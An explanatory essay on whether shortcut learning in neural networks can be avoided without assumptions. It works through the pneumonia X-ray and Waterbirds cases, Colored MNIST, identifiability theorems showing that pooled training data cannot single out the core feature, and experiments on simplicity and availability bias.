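# Whether shortcut learning can be avoided without assumptions about the training data

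## What is a shortcut, and what would count as avoiding it without assumptions?

In machine learning, a shortcut is an input feature that predicts the correct answer in the training data but whose relation to the answer changes elsewhere. A program that seems to recognise cows may be responding to the grass they usually stand on, and so fail on a cow photographed on a beach. Researchers have found shortcuts in image recognition, language processing and medicine, and have proposed many remedies. It is less clear whether a remedy can work from the training data alone, with no assumption about how those data came about.

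In supervised learning, an algorithm receives examples, each of which pairs an input (such as an image) with a label (the right answer), and returns a predictor, a function that assigns a label to any new input. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the predictor with the lowest average error on the training examples. Developers usually set aside a random part of the data as a test set before training and measure accuracy on it. Because the split is random, the test set follows the same distribution as the training set, and whatever predicts the label in one predicts it in the other. A predictor that relies on a shortcut therefore does well on the test set. Its failure shows up only in out-of-distribution accuracy, which is measured on data from a different distribution, here one where the shortcut no longer works.

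*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the objects moved, because it had learned their location. At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the data favours shape, though most people would pick it. A footnote adds that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have used the location shortcut. So the choice between rules came from the learner. Whatever makes an algorithm learn one function rather than another that fits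 the training data equally well is called its inductive bias.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

The best-known medical case comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of scans from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from an Indiana network. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive scan higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

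A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH scans together scored 0.931 on new scans from the same two sources and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. But it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on the NIH scans alone. Much of the pooled score therefore came from telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

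A controlled version of the experiment is more telling. Zech and colleagues drew training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. With 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on new scans from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the first figure rose to 0.899 and the Indiana figure fell to 0.641. (The Indiana set held just 39 pneumonia cases, so its numbers are rough.)

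The team also trained a separate network to identify the hospital a scan came from, and the evidence about the metal token that technicians place on patients concerns that network. Later accounts often say that the pneumonia detector had learned to use the token, and The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, an article for general readers, says the detector used nothing else. The hospital classifier was right on 99.95% of NIH scans. Cropping out the token would not have removed the shortcut, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH scan were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

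### Waterbirds and Colored MNIST

Hospital data is poorly suited to studying shortcuts because nobody knows everything that differs between hospitals. Most of the research uses datasets with a planted shortcut, and two of these are especially common.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both. The background is the shortcut, and the bird is the core feature, meaning the feature whose relation to the label stays the same wherever the task is posed.

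Label and background divide the images into four groups, where a group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the shortcut. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. These are counterexamples, meaning training examples on which the shortcut points to the wrong label. A network with standard training classified every training image correctly, including the counterexamples. Its test accuracy averaged 97.3% when Sagawa and colleagues weighted the groups by their share of the training data, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, was 60.0%. Worst-group accuracy is the usual measure of reliance on a shortcut, because ordinary cases dominate the average and hide poor accuracy on the worst group.

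*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) builds Colored MNIST from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 get one label and 5 to 9 the other, and a random quarter of the labels are then flipped, so a rule that identifies every digit correctly is right only 75% of the time. Each image is also red or green. Colour disagrees with the label in 20% of cases in one part of the training data, 10% in another, and 90% in the test data. Each of these three parts is an environment, meaning a source or condition of data collection, such as a hospital or a year, within which the shortcut (here, colour) has a fixed relation to the label. Standard training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A network given the same images in grey scored 73.0% on the test environment.

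The two datasets differ in whether ignoring the shortcut lowers training accuracy, which matters for every remedy. In Waterbirds the bird determines the label, so a model can ignore the background without losing training accuracy. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes this pattern, a fully informative core feature beside an imperfect shortcut, as one of the most canonical cases. In Colored MNIST, a model that ignores colour reaches 75% training accuracy, while one that uses only colour reaches about 85%. Minimising training error on this dataset therefore leads the model to rely on colour, and a larger sample would not change that.

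Researchers have worked on the problem under several names. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists domain generalisation, invariant learning, group robustness, shortcut learning and simplicity bias as related fields. Each has its own vocabulary, though most terms can be translated from one field to another.

| Term | Example | Other names in the literature |
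|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Background in Waterbirds, colour in Colored MNIST | Spurious feature or attribute, nuisance, bias, Clever Hans cue |
| Core feature | The bird, the digit's shape | Invariant, stable, semantic, intended or signal feature |
| Environment | One of the two parts of the Colored MNIST training data | Domain |
| Group | All waterbirds on land | Subpopulation |
| Counterexample | One waterbird on land | Bias-conflicting example, minority example |
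| Standard training | Lowest average error on the training images | Empirical risk minimisation, ERM |

"Confounder" is also widely used, but it is misleading. In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause that makes two other variables move together. In the causal diagram that *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) draws for Waterbirds, the confounder is the bird itself, which influences both the label and the location of the photo.

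### Why "spurious" depends on the purpose

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other and coincidence or a common cause explains the link. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the word and mostly dropped the meaning. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, went through 287 papers and found 12 that relied on causality. The rest judged a correlation by what it does. In 126 papers the complaint was that it fails to generalise, in 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it causes harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it. (Many papers gave more than one reason.)

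A correlation can count as a shortcut by one of these standards and not by another. The height of the tides and the brightness of the night sky are correlated because the moon's phase drives both. The link is spurious by the textbook definition, but it is stable, and Bell and Wang point out that a model could predict tides from brightness reasonably well. A correlation can also hold everywhere and still be unwanted. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays that show a collapsed lung also show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube. Such a model could score well at many hospitals and still miss the untreated emergency department patients it is meant for.

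Waterbirds depends on a judgement of this kind. The background is a shortcut when the task is to name the bird, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* observes that the bird is the shortcut when the task is to name the habitat. Suppose every waterbird in the training set stood on water and every landbird on land. The datasets for the two tasks would then contain the same images divided into the same two groups, and no calculation on them could determine which task their maker had in mind.

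Formal definitions lead to the same conclusion. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, note that the field has no unified definition of a shortcut and find three in use: a feature that fails when the distribution shifts, one that has no causal link to the label, or one that breaks under small adversarial changes to the input. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* makes the first definition exact. Among examples with a given label, a feature is core if its distribution is the same in training and testing, and a shortcut if its distribution differs.

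*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) instead requires a shortcut to carry information about the label that the core feature lacks in training, and to carry no information about the label in deployment. This condition would exclude two standard benchmarks. In Waterbirds, the bird already determines the label, so the background adds no information even in training. In Colored MNIST, colour still predicts the label at test time, though the correlation is reversed. These exclusions are a reason to prefer the looser definition, which requires only that a relation changes. Under both definitions, though, whether a feature is a shortcut depends on how the training data compare with some other data, and the learner has only the training data.

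### The question

Avoiding shortcuts may still be possible even though what counts as a shortcut depends on the model's purpose. Once someone has specified the task and where the model will be used, there is a right answer about which features keep their relation to the label. The remaining question is whether an algorithm can find that answer.

An algorithm would receive unlimited pairs of inputs and labels from a single training distribution, but no environment or group labels, no description of the task and no examples from elsewhere. To avoid shortcut learning without assumptions, it would have to guarantee a predictor about as accurate as the best rule that uses only core features, on every test distribution where those features keep their relation to the label and the shortcut's relation changes. On Colored MNIST, that would mean close to 75% accuracy in the test environment. The same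 algorithm would also have to succeed on a dataset where colour is the core feature and shape is the shortcut.

Avoiding shortcuts "without assumptions" still requires some assumption. No function does well on every conceivable test distribution, because for any relation it relies on, some distribution reverses that relation. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) states that, without data from the test domain, one must at least assume that something carries over from training to testing. The question above already assumes that a stable core feature exists, but gives no information about which feature it is.

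Avoiding shortcuts without assumptions also requires a guarantee, not just a good score. A method that raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds may do so because its hidden assumption happens to be true of Waterbirds. The statistical question is whether the core feature is identifiable, meaning that all explanations that fit the data distribution agree on it. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove that input-label pairs alone do not identify the core feature, and attribute the success of existing methods to inductive biases in the algorithm, the model or the data.

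If something has to be added, it can enter in six places.

- The shortcut's strength: one can assume that the shortcut fails often enough in training to leave useful counterexamples, which rules out complete correlation, the case where it agrees with the label on every training example.
- Variation across sources: invariant learning looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all environments, and so assumes that the shortcut's relation differs visibly between them.
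- The order of learning: some methods train a biased model, built to rely on the shortcut, so that a second model can avoid what it uses, and one of the most popular, Just Train Twice, presupposes that networks learn shortcuts faster than core features, as *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) notes.
- The content of the input: a developer who knows roughly where the core feature lies can destroy it, by scrambling an image for instance, and see what still predicts the label.
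- The test distribution: Sagawa and colleagues use prior knowledge of the shortcut to define the groups, and then prepare the model for any mixture of them.
- The learner's own preferences: neural networks have a simplicity bias, an inductive bias toward simple functions and easily extracted features, and one can hope that the core feature is the simple one.

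## Can the training data alone show which feature is the shortcut?

Lin and colleagues prove that input-label pairs do not identify the core feature, starting from an example small enough to check by hand. The label Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two features, X1 and X2, are also 0 or 1. The numbers come from Colored MNIST, so X1 can stand for a digit's shape and X2 for its colour. The training data come from two environments of equal size, with no record of which environment each example came from.

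Two processes could have produced these data. In the first, shape is the core feature. A shape is chosen at random, the label matches it 75% of the time, and the colour then matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second, colour is the core feature. A colour is chosen at random, the label matches it 85% of the time, and the shape then matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

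Pooling the environments averages the shortcut's rate of agreement with the label. The average is 85% for colour in the first process and 75% for shape in the second, so under both processes shape matches the label in 75% of the pooled examples and colour in 85%. For a given label, whether shape matches is independent of whether colour does, so the probability of each combination is the product of the two separate probabilities.

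| Features that match the label | First process (shape is core) | Second process (colour is core) | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 0.0375 |

These four shares and the even split between the labels fully describe the pooled data. Every correlation, significance test or fitted model depends only on them, so it is the same under both processes.

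The difference would appear in test data where the shortcut agrees with the label only 10% of the time. If the first process is the true one, a model that follows shape would score 75% and a model that follows colour would score 10%. If the second process is the true one, the shape model would score 10% and the colour model 85%.

Standard training picks colour, the better predictor in the training data. Someone who distrusts features that predict too well would pick the weaker one, shape. A model that chooses between the two at random for each image scores 42.5% under the first process and 47.5% under the second, which is worse in both cases than the 50% expected from guessing the label at random.

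### Colored MNIST and its reversed twin

Colored MNIST follows the first process. Lin and colleagues built MCOLOR to follow the second, so its label depends on the digit's colour and the shape is the shortcut. In both test sets, the shortcut agrees with the label 10% of the time.

They ran the same methods on both. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) infers the missing environment labels from a biased model's predictions. Learning from failure (LfF) gives extra weight to the examples a biased model gets wrong. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method for which Arjovsky and colleagues designed Colored MNIST, was given the true environment labels. For comparison, they also trained a model on the core feature alone. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

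| Method | Environment labels | Colored MNIST, training | Colored MNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, core feature only | No | 75.2 | 72.1 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Standard training | No | 86.4 | 14.5 | 86.3 | 80.1 |
| LfF | No | 76.7 | 21.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 72.5 | 67.2 | 74.0 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 71.4 | 66.4 | 84.9 | 84.7 |

EIIL does slightly better than IRM on Colored MNIST without the environment labels that IRM uses, but it scores only 17.8% on MCOLOR. Standard training and LfF do well on MCOLOR but badly on Colored MNIST. Among the methods that were not told which feature was the core one, only IRM did well on both datasets.

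Each method without environment labels has nearly the same training accuracy on both datasets, as expected, since the datasets are statistically identical without those labels. EIIL relied on shape both times, but shape was the correct feature in only one of the datasets. IRM, which uses the labels, had a training accuracy of 71.4% on the first dataset and 84.9% on the second. These figures are close to the 75% and 85% that shape and colour respectively allow, so the labels did change what IRM learned.

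### From one example to a theorem

Lin and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the problem in the example does not depend on the numbers chosen. Their result covers any distribution of inputs and labels, pooled from several environments, in which some features are core and others are shortcuts. The features can always be divided differently, with at least one of the original shortcuts now counted as core, so that some process built on the new division produces exactly the same distribution.

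The proof is a recipe for building the rival process. In the simplest case, with one core feature and one shortcut, it swaps their roles:

1. Draw the old shortcut from the distribution it has in the data.
2. Draw the label from the distribution it has in the data for that value of the shortcut.
3. Draw the old core feature from the distribution it has for that label and that shortcut.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives the original joint distribution, since P(shortcut) × P(label | shortcut) × P(core | label, shortcut) is one way of factoring it. Applying the recipe to the first process above gives the pooled version of the second process.

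These draws can be written as a causal process, in which each variable is a fixed function of its causes and some independent noise. A random number between 0 and 1 is enough noise to produce any distribution. For example, when the colour is 1, the label is 0 if the random number is at most 0.15 and 1 otherwise, which reproduces the 85% agreement. If there are several core features, the recipe swaps only one of them for the shortcut. Rival explanations can therefore be partly right, which makes them harder to dismiss.

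Lin and colleagues define an "invariant" feature as a direct cause of the label. They concede that the literature has no single definition, but they use this one because the probability of the label given its direct causes stays the same under any intervention on the other variables. With this definition, the theorem is close to the familiar fact in causal inference that a chain of three variables has the same joint distribution in either direction. In the first process, shape influences the label and the label influences colour, while the second process reverses both influences.

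This definition of an invariant feature is narrower than the one usually needed in practice. Pneumonia causes the shadow on an X-ray. Because the shadow is not a cause of the disease, it doesn't count as an invariant feature, even though a radiologist may want the model to use it to predict the disease.

### Failure even where 90% accuracy is attainable

Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Nuisances via Negativa*, reach an impossibility result that does not require the core feature to be a cause. They consider families of distributions whose members all have the form

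p_D(y, z, s, x) = p(y, s) · p_D(z | y) · p(x | z, s)

where y is the label, s the core feature, z the shortcut and x the input. Only the middle factor carries the subscript D, so from one member of the family to the next nothing changes except the shortcut's relation to the label. Their Theorem 1 holds that for any learning algorithm there is a family of this kind in which a single predictor is 90% accurate on every member, while the algorithm, trained on data from one member, gets at most 50% on some member.

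The proof uses two families of distributions. In both, labels are +1 or −1 with equal probability, the core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut agrees with it a fraction ρ of the time, where ρ can be anything from 0 to 1. The input lists the core feature first in one family and the shortcut first in the other. When ρ is 0.9, the two features are equally reliable and swapping them changes nothing, so both families contain the same distribution. The training data come from that shared distribution.

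Next, Puli and colleagues show that only one predictor beats chance on every member of the first family. To show this, they need only the two extremes, where the shortcut is always right (ρ = 1) or always wrong (ρ = 0). Each of the four possible inputs has opposite labels at the two extremes.

| Input (first, second) | Label and frequency if the shortcut is always right | Label and frequency if the shortcut is always wrong |
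|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | +1, 45% | −1, 5% |
| (−1, −1) | −1, 45% | +1, 5% |
| (+1, −1) | −1, 5% | +1, 45% |
| (−1, +1) | +1, 5% | −1, 45% |

A predictor gives one answer per input, so in each row its score includes the percentage from only one column. The predictor that copies the first feature gets all four of the 45% entries and scores 90% at both extremes. Suppose a predictor misses one of them, say the one in the top row. To score above 50% when the shortcut is always right, it must get the other 45% entry and both 5% entries in that column. It then misses both 45% entries in the other column, where it scores 5%. The same reasoning applies to the other rows. Puli and colleagues confirm the result by listing all 16 possible predictors, of which 15 score 50% or less at one extreme or the other.

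The second step takes the surviving predictor to the second family, where the first feature is the shortcut. When the shortcut is always wrong, copying it gives an accuracy of zero. So any predictor that beats chance throughout the first family fails on a member of the second, and by symmetry the reverse holds too. An algorithm receives the same training data in either case and has no way to adapt its answer. (Random guesses do not get round this. Averaging the scores over both families shows that no randomised predictor can exceed 50% on all of the extreme members.)

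The two features in this example are equally strong, so the training data give an algorithm no basis for a policy such as "trust the weaker feature". In the digit example, an algorithm with that policy would at least be right about one of the two worlds for a stated reason.

Pooling data from different environments can also create exact ties. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) considers graphs made of an invariant piece and a spurious piece, each with a number that sets how strongly it correlates with the label. The invariant piece's number is 0.2 in both environments, while the spurious piece's is 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other. With environment labels, the two pieces are easy to tell apart. In the pooled data, both numbers are 0.2, and two methods designed to infer the missing environments, MoleOOD and GIL, did worse than standard training.

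All of these results restrict how the test distribution may differ from the training distribution. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) observe in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that without any restriction, one can imagine for any yes-or-no classifier an environment where every correct label is the opposite of the classifier's output. Its error there is 100%, so no method can bring the worst-case error below 100%.

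That argument is correct but has little to do with shortcuts, because it applies equally to a model that relies only on the core feature. Puli and colleagues do limit the test environments, in ways that favor the model. They assume that the core feature always has the same relation to the label and that 90% accuracy is always attainable. Their theorem shows that these limits are still not enough.

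### How these results differ from "no free lunch"

People often summarise the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, as "all learning algorithms are equivalent". *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with an algorithm that predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the outcomes of the previous mornings. There are eight possible histories. Every algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in the last. If all eight histories are equally likely, every algorithm has an expected error of one half.

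The original theorems extend this to classification. Every algorithm is right half the time on inputs outside its training set when its accuracy is averaged uniformly over all ways of labelling the possible inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, like earlier critics, object to the uniform average because treating all labellings as equally likely assumes that the examples already seen carry no information about the rest, which makes learning impossible from the start.

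That objection does not apply to the results about shortcuts, which involve no average over tasks and need only two processes, both orderly. The cause of the failure is also different. No-free-lunch theorems concern inputs that the learner has not seen, but in the example of Puli and colleagues there are only four possible inputs, and the training data can contain each of them a million times. The learner can predict as well as possible on the training distribution and still fail, because the test distribution is different. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes tasks on which a learner generalises poorly from failures on out-of-distribution examples.

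Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker version of no free lunch. They argue that for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly while another such algorithm does well. The theorem of Puli and colleagues has the same logical form. But the best-known textbook version of no free lunch applies only to training sets that cover at most half of the possible inputs, so it stops applying once the sample is large enough, whereas the shortcut results hold for samples of any size.

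A second theorem by Ahuja and colleagues falls between the two kinds. It concerns linear classifiers when the training data leaves a gap between the core features of the two classes. Many boundaries through the gap separate the training examples equally well. If a test environment has examples inside the gap, some of those boundaries will misclassify them, and the training data doesn't show which. As in the no-free-lunch theorem, the errors come from inputs that the training data never covered, and they arise even if the learner already knows which features are core.

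### What more data and better networks can change

The calculations above use the exact distribution, as if the training set were infinite. Collecting more examples gives a better estimate of the figure 0.6375 but does not rule out either process. Tuning a model on held-out data does not help either, because in the digit example it would favour colour whichever process generated the data.

Even environment labels don't help if the environments are too alike. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study a model in which all variables are normally distributed and the shortcut depends on the label. They show that if this dependence is the same in every environment, the core features cannot be identified at any sample size. If it were the same at a hundred hospitals, for example, their data would be no more useful for identifying the core features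 than data from one.

Even when the core feature is identifiable, finding it may take unreasonably long. Zhou and colleagues construct problems that an exhaustive search could solve with a moderate number of examples, but any fast algorithm that solved them would also solve another problem they assume is computationally hard. This result depends on that assumption and concerns worst cases. When the core feature is not identifiable, more computing power or time would not help.

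Architecture affects which feature a network learns, as with the convolutional network that could not use location to tell stars from moons. But the pooled digit data are the same under both processes, so a new architecture would produce the same model under both, apart from the randomness of training. If the new architecture makes the network follow shape, it fixes the failure on Colored MNIST but causes one on MCOLOR.

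*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) makes a similar claim about a causal variant of shortcut learning, in which a model learns how the label varies with an observed input instead of how the label would respond if someone changed that input. According to the paper, more data, better architectures and standard regularisation cannot resolve the problem because observational data cannot distinguish these two relationships. This is right in the sense that none of these methods can guarantee a solution, but some architectures may still learn the intended feature.

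The paper calls for evidence from interventions, and the digit example shows why that would work. Suppose someone could repaint a digit before its label was generated. Under the first process, the new colour would have no effect on the label. Under the second, the label would match the new colour 85% of the time. A few dozen repainted digits would almost certainly show which process produced the data, which no number of ordinary training examples can do.

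### Is the rival process contrived?

The strongest objection to this argument is that the rival process is invented, while real tasks are not arbitrary. People label digits by their shape. A process in which the colour determines the label, and the shape is then chosen to match, may exist only in a proof.

The objection has some force against the general theorem. Applied to Waterbirds, the recipe of Lin and colleagues produces a process in which the background comes first and largely determines the label, and a bird is then chosen to match the label. Nobody thinks the dataset was made this way. But a rival process can be plausible. Colour is the core feature when the task is to sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, and the background is the core feature in Waterbirds when the task is to name the habitat. In the digit example, the two processes are also equally simple, since they differ only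 in which feature comes first and in a few percentages.

By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the first process after seeing the data equal the odds beforehand times the ratio of the data's probability under the first process to their probability under the second. Here that ratio is 1 for every possible dataset, however large, so the data never change the odds. If two people start with opposite odds, such as 99 to 1 for and against shape, they will disagree just as much after seeing the data. Rejecting the second process as contrived therefore means adopting a prior, a weighting of the possible explanations that does not come from the data. That prior may well be sensible, but it is still an assumption, and in this case it alone decides the answer.

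A more ambitious form of the objection tries to replace such case-by-case judgements with a general fact about the world. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real datasets have low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can reproduce them, and that neural networks are biased towards such data. They used trained networks to compress the labels of image and tabular datasets far more than random labels could be compressed. They also turned tables of flight delays and advertising clicks into images, and found that networks built for computer vision still generalised. Even language models with random, untrained weights assigned higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions.

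A preference for simplicity is a good answer to theorems that average over all labellings, because nearly all of those labellings are incompressible noise. It does not help to choose between the two digit processes, since they generate the same data, which are equally compressible under either explanation. If we apply the preference to the predictors instead, it selects colour, which is the shortcut on Colored MNIST. A program that checks a digit's colour is much shorter than one that recognises its shape.

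"Simple" is also less neutral than it sounds. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of an unknown function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with values in the same range. It maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it maps 0 to 0. But the function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, fits the three observations just as well and maps 0 to 9.

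One could argue that a straight line is unlikely to fit by accident because there are so few of them, but the same argument supports the odd-looking rival. This setting has 361 straight lines and also 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which include the rival. Anyone who finds the second class artificial already prefers straight lines. More generally, Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior can be presented as a preference for simplicity, given a language with short descriptions for whatever the prior favours.

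Experience with past tasks can refine a prior about which feature to prefer, but it cannot supply the first prior. If shape was the core feature in a thousand earlier tasks, it seems reasonable to expect the same in the next one, but that expectation already relies on a prior. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that learning what to expect of future tasks from past ones is itself a learning problem, so the same counting argument applies. For any record of past tasks, each possibility for the next task is consistent with the same number of continuations.

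They argue that some priors are better than others. They recommend preferring programs that are short relative to the information one already holds, and prove that a competing predictor can do better only to the extent that its own code contains information about the data. In the digit example, the missing information is a single bit: whether shape or colour came first.

A learning algorithm that needs that bit can still be justified. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms are best understood as taking two inputs, the data and a model that the user chooses, and that they can be justified relative to that model. A developer who knows that people assigned the original MNIST labels by reading the digits has such a model, and can rule out the second process before training. Equivalent knowledge about chest X-rays from several hospitals is harder to get.

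The theorems show that every algorithm fails in some cases, but not how often a developer will run into one, so they don't make shortcut learning unavoidable in practice. If most real shortcuts share some trait, such as being easier to learn than the core feature, then a method that exploits the trait can avoid most of them. EIIL avoided the colour shortcut on Colored MNIST without environment labels, but its reliance on shape became visible only when someone built a dataset where shape was the wrong feature to use. Lin and colleagues call on researchers to discuss such inductive biases more explicitly.

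## Which feature does a network choose when the data do not decide?

Networks trained in the standard way relied on colour in both digit datasets because colour was the better predictor. The choice is harder to explain when two features predict the label equally well. In such cases, networks consistently rely on the same kind of feature, and the usual explanation is simplicity bias.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives a testable definition of a feature's simplicity. A classifier's decision boundary is the surface in input space where its predicted label changes. The fewer straight pieces a boundary needs to predict the label as well as the feature allows, the simpler the feature. If a feature is above 0.1 for all positive examples and below −0.1 for all negative ones, one piece is enough. If the two labels alternate in five bands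 along the feature's range, the boundary needs four pieces.

To find out which feature a trained network was using, they shuffled the values of one feature among the test examples, which destroyed its relation to the label and left everything else intact. If accuracy dropped to 50%, the network depended on that feature, and if the outputs stayed the same, it did not use it.

Shah and colleagues trained several types of network on artificial data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied entirely on the simplest feature, even when the data contained one simple feature and 249 complex ones. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the complex features.

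### Digits stacked on photographs

The best-known version of the experiment uses collages that join a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset to a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Images in one class pair a zero with a car, and images in the other pair a one with a truck. The digit and the photograph are perfectly correlated, so either is enough to determine the label.

Four widely used image networks, including ResNet50 and DenseNet121, reached 100% accuracy on the collages. Shuffling the digits scrambled their predictions, but shuffling the photographs had no effect. A network that saw only the photograph half of each collage still got 95.4% right, so the photographs were not much harder to classify than the digits.

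Networks can rely on a simple feature even when a complex one is more accurate. In another artificial dataset, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature correct only 95% of the time and each complex feature always correct. The networks still used the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data from the same distribution. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes and two other training settings did not change this. Simplicity bias thus lowered accuracy even without a change of distribution.

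*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) qualifies these results. It returns to the collages and finds that the highest-ranked components of the trained networks do respond to the photographs. A network may therefore hold information about both halves of the image even when its answers depend on only one. The difference between holding information and using it matters for methods such as Deep Feature Reweighting, which assume that the network already contains the core feature and only needs to give it more weight.

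Networks also do not always choose the feature with a straight boundary. *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021) added a signal to CIFAR-10 photographs that a straight boundary could separate perfectly, and varied the signal's direction in the space of inputs. Networks relied on the signal alone when it lay along one of the few directions that their architecture separates most easily. They did not always do so along other directions, although the boundary was just as straight. A feature's simplicity therefore depends partly on the network, which counting the pieces of a boundary does not capture.

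### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, describe the choice in terms of a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A purely statistical learner would choose features by predictivity alone, so any preference for a more available feature beyond what its predictivity warrants is a bias of the network.

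To vary the two quantities separately, they generated artificial data from two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each number tends to be positive for one label and negative for the other, and its predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. The network does not see these numbers. It sees a list of 100 values,

x = α_s · z_s · w_s + α_c · z_c · w_c

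where w_s and w_c are fixed random directions and the two α's set how strongly each feature is amplified. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available and leaves its predictivity unchanged. (They also made features less available by passing them through random nonlinear layers, which the network then has to undo.)

Some use of the shortcut is justified in this setting because it carries information about the label, so Hermann and colleagues compared each network with the statistically best classifier. They tested both on a grid of 900 combinations of the hidden numbers and calculated how much more closely the answers followed the shortcut than the core feature. They defined shortcut bias as the network's figure minus the best classifier's. It ranges from −1 to 1, and one network they show in detail scored 0.53.

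When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When a shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it than on a more predictive core feature that was right 90% of the time. This bias toward available features was larger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it, which makes sense because a linear model can cancel any amplification by shrinking the matching weight. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias.

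They also derived a formula for the trade-off between predictivity and amplification in wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. According to the formula, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a · μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero, which rises with predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's. A feature that is right only 60% of the time would need about five times the amplification of the 90% feature.

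These thresholds show which feature the bias favors but not how strongly, and the bias may be tiny near the threshold. The two features differ only in the ninth derivative of the paper's sensitivity measure, and the experiments on depth used an amplification ratio of 64. The derivation also assumes tightly clustered data and uses an approximation instead of the exact formula for ReLU networks.

The matching theorem, that linear networks have no bias, is weaker than it sounds. Its measure of bias tracks changes in the mix of functions that a network combines. In this analysis a linear network has only one function, so its measured bias is zero by construction, even though that function still weights each hidden number by the square of its amplification. The experiments are better evidence that linear and nonlinear models differ.

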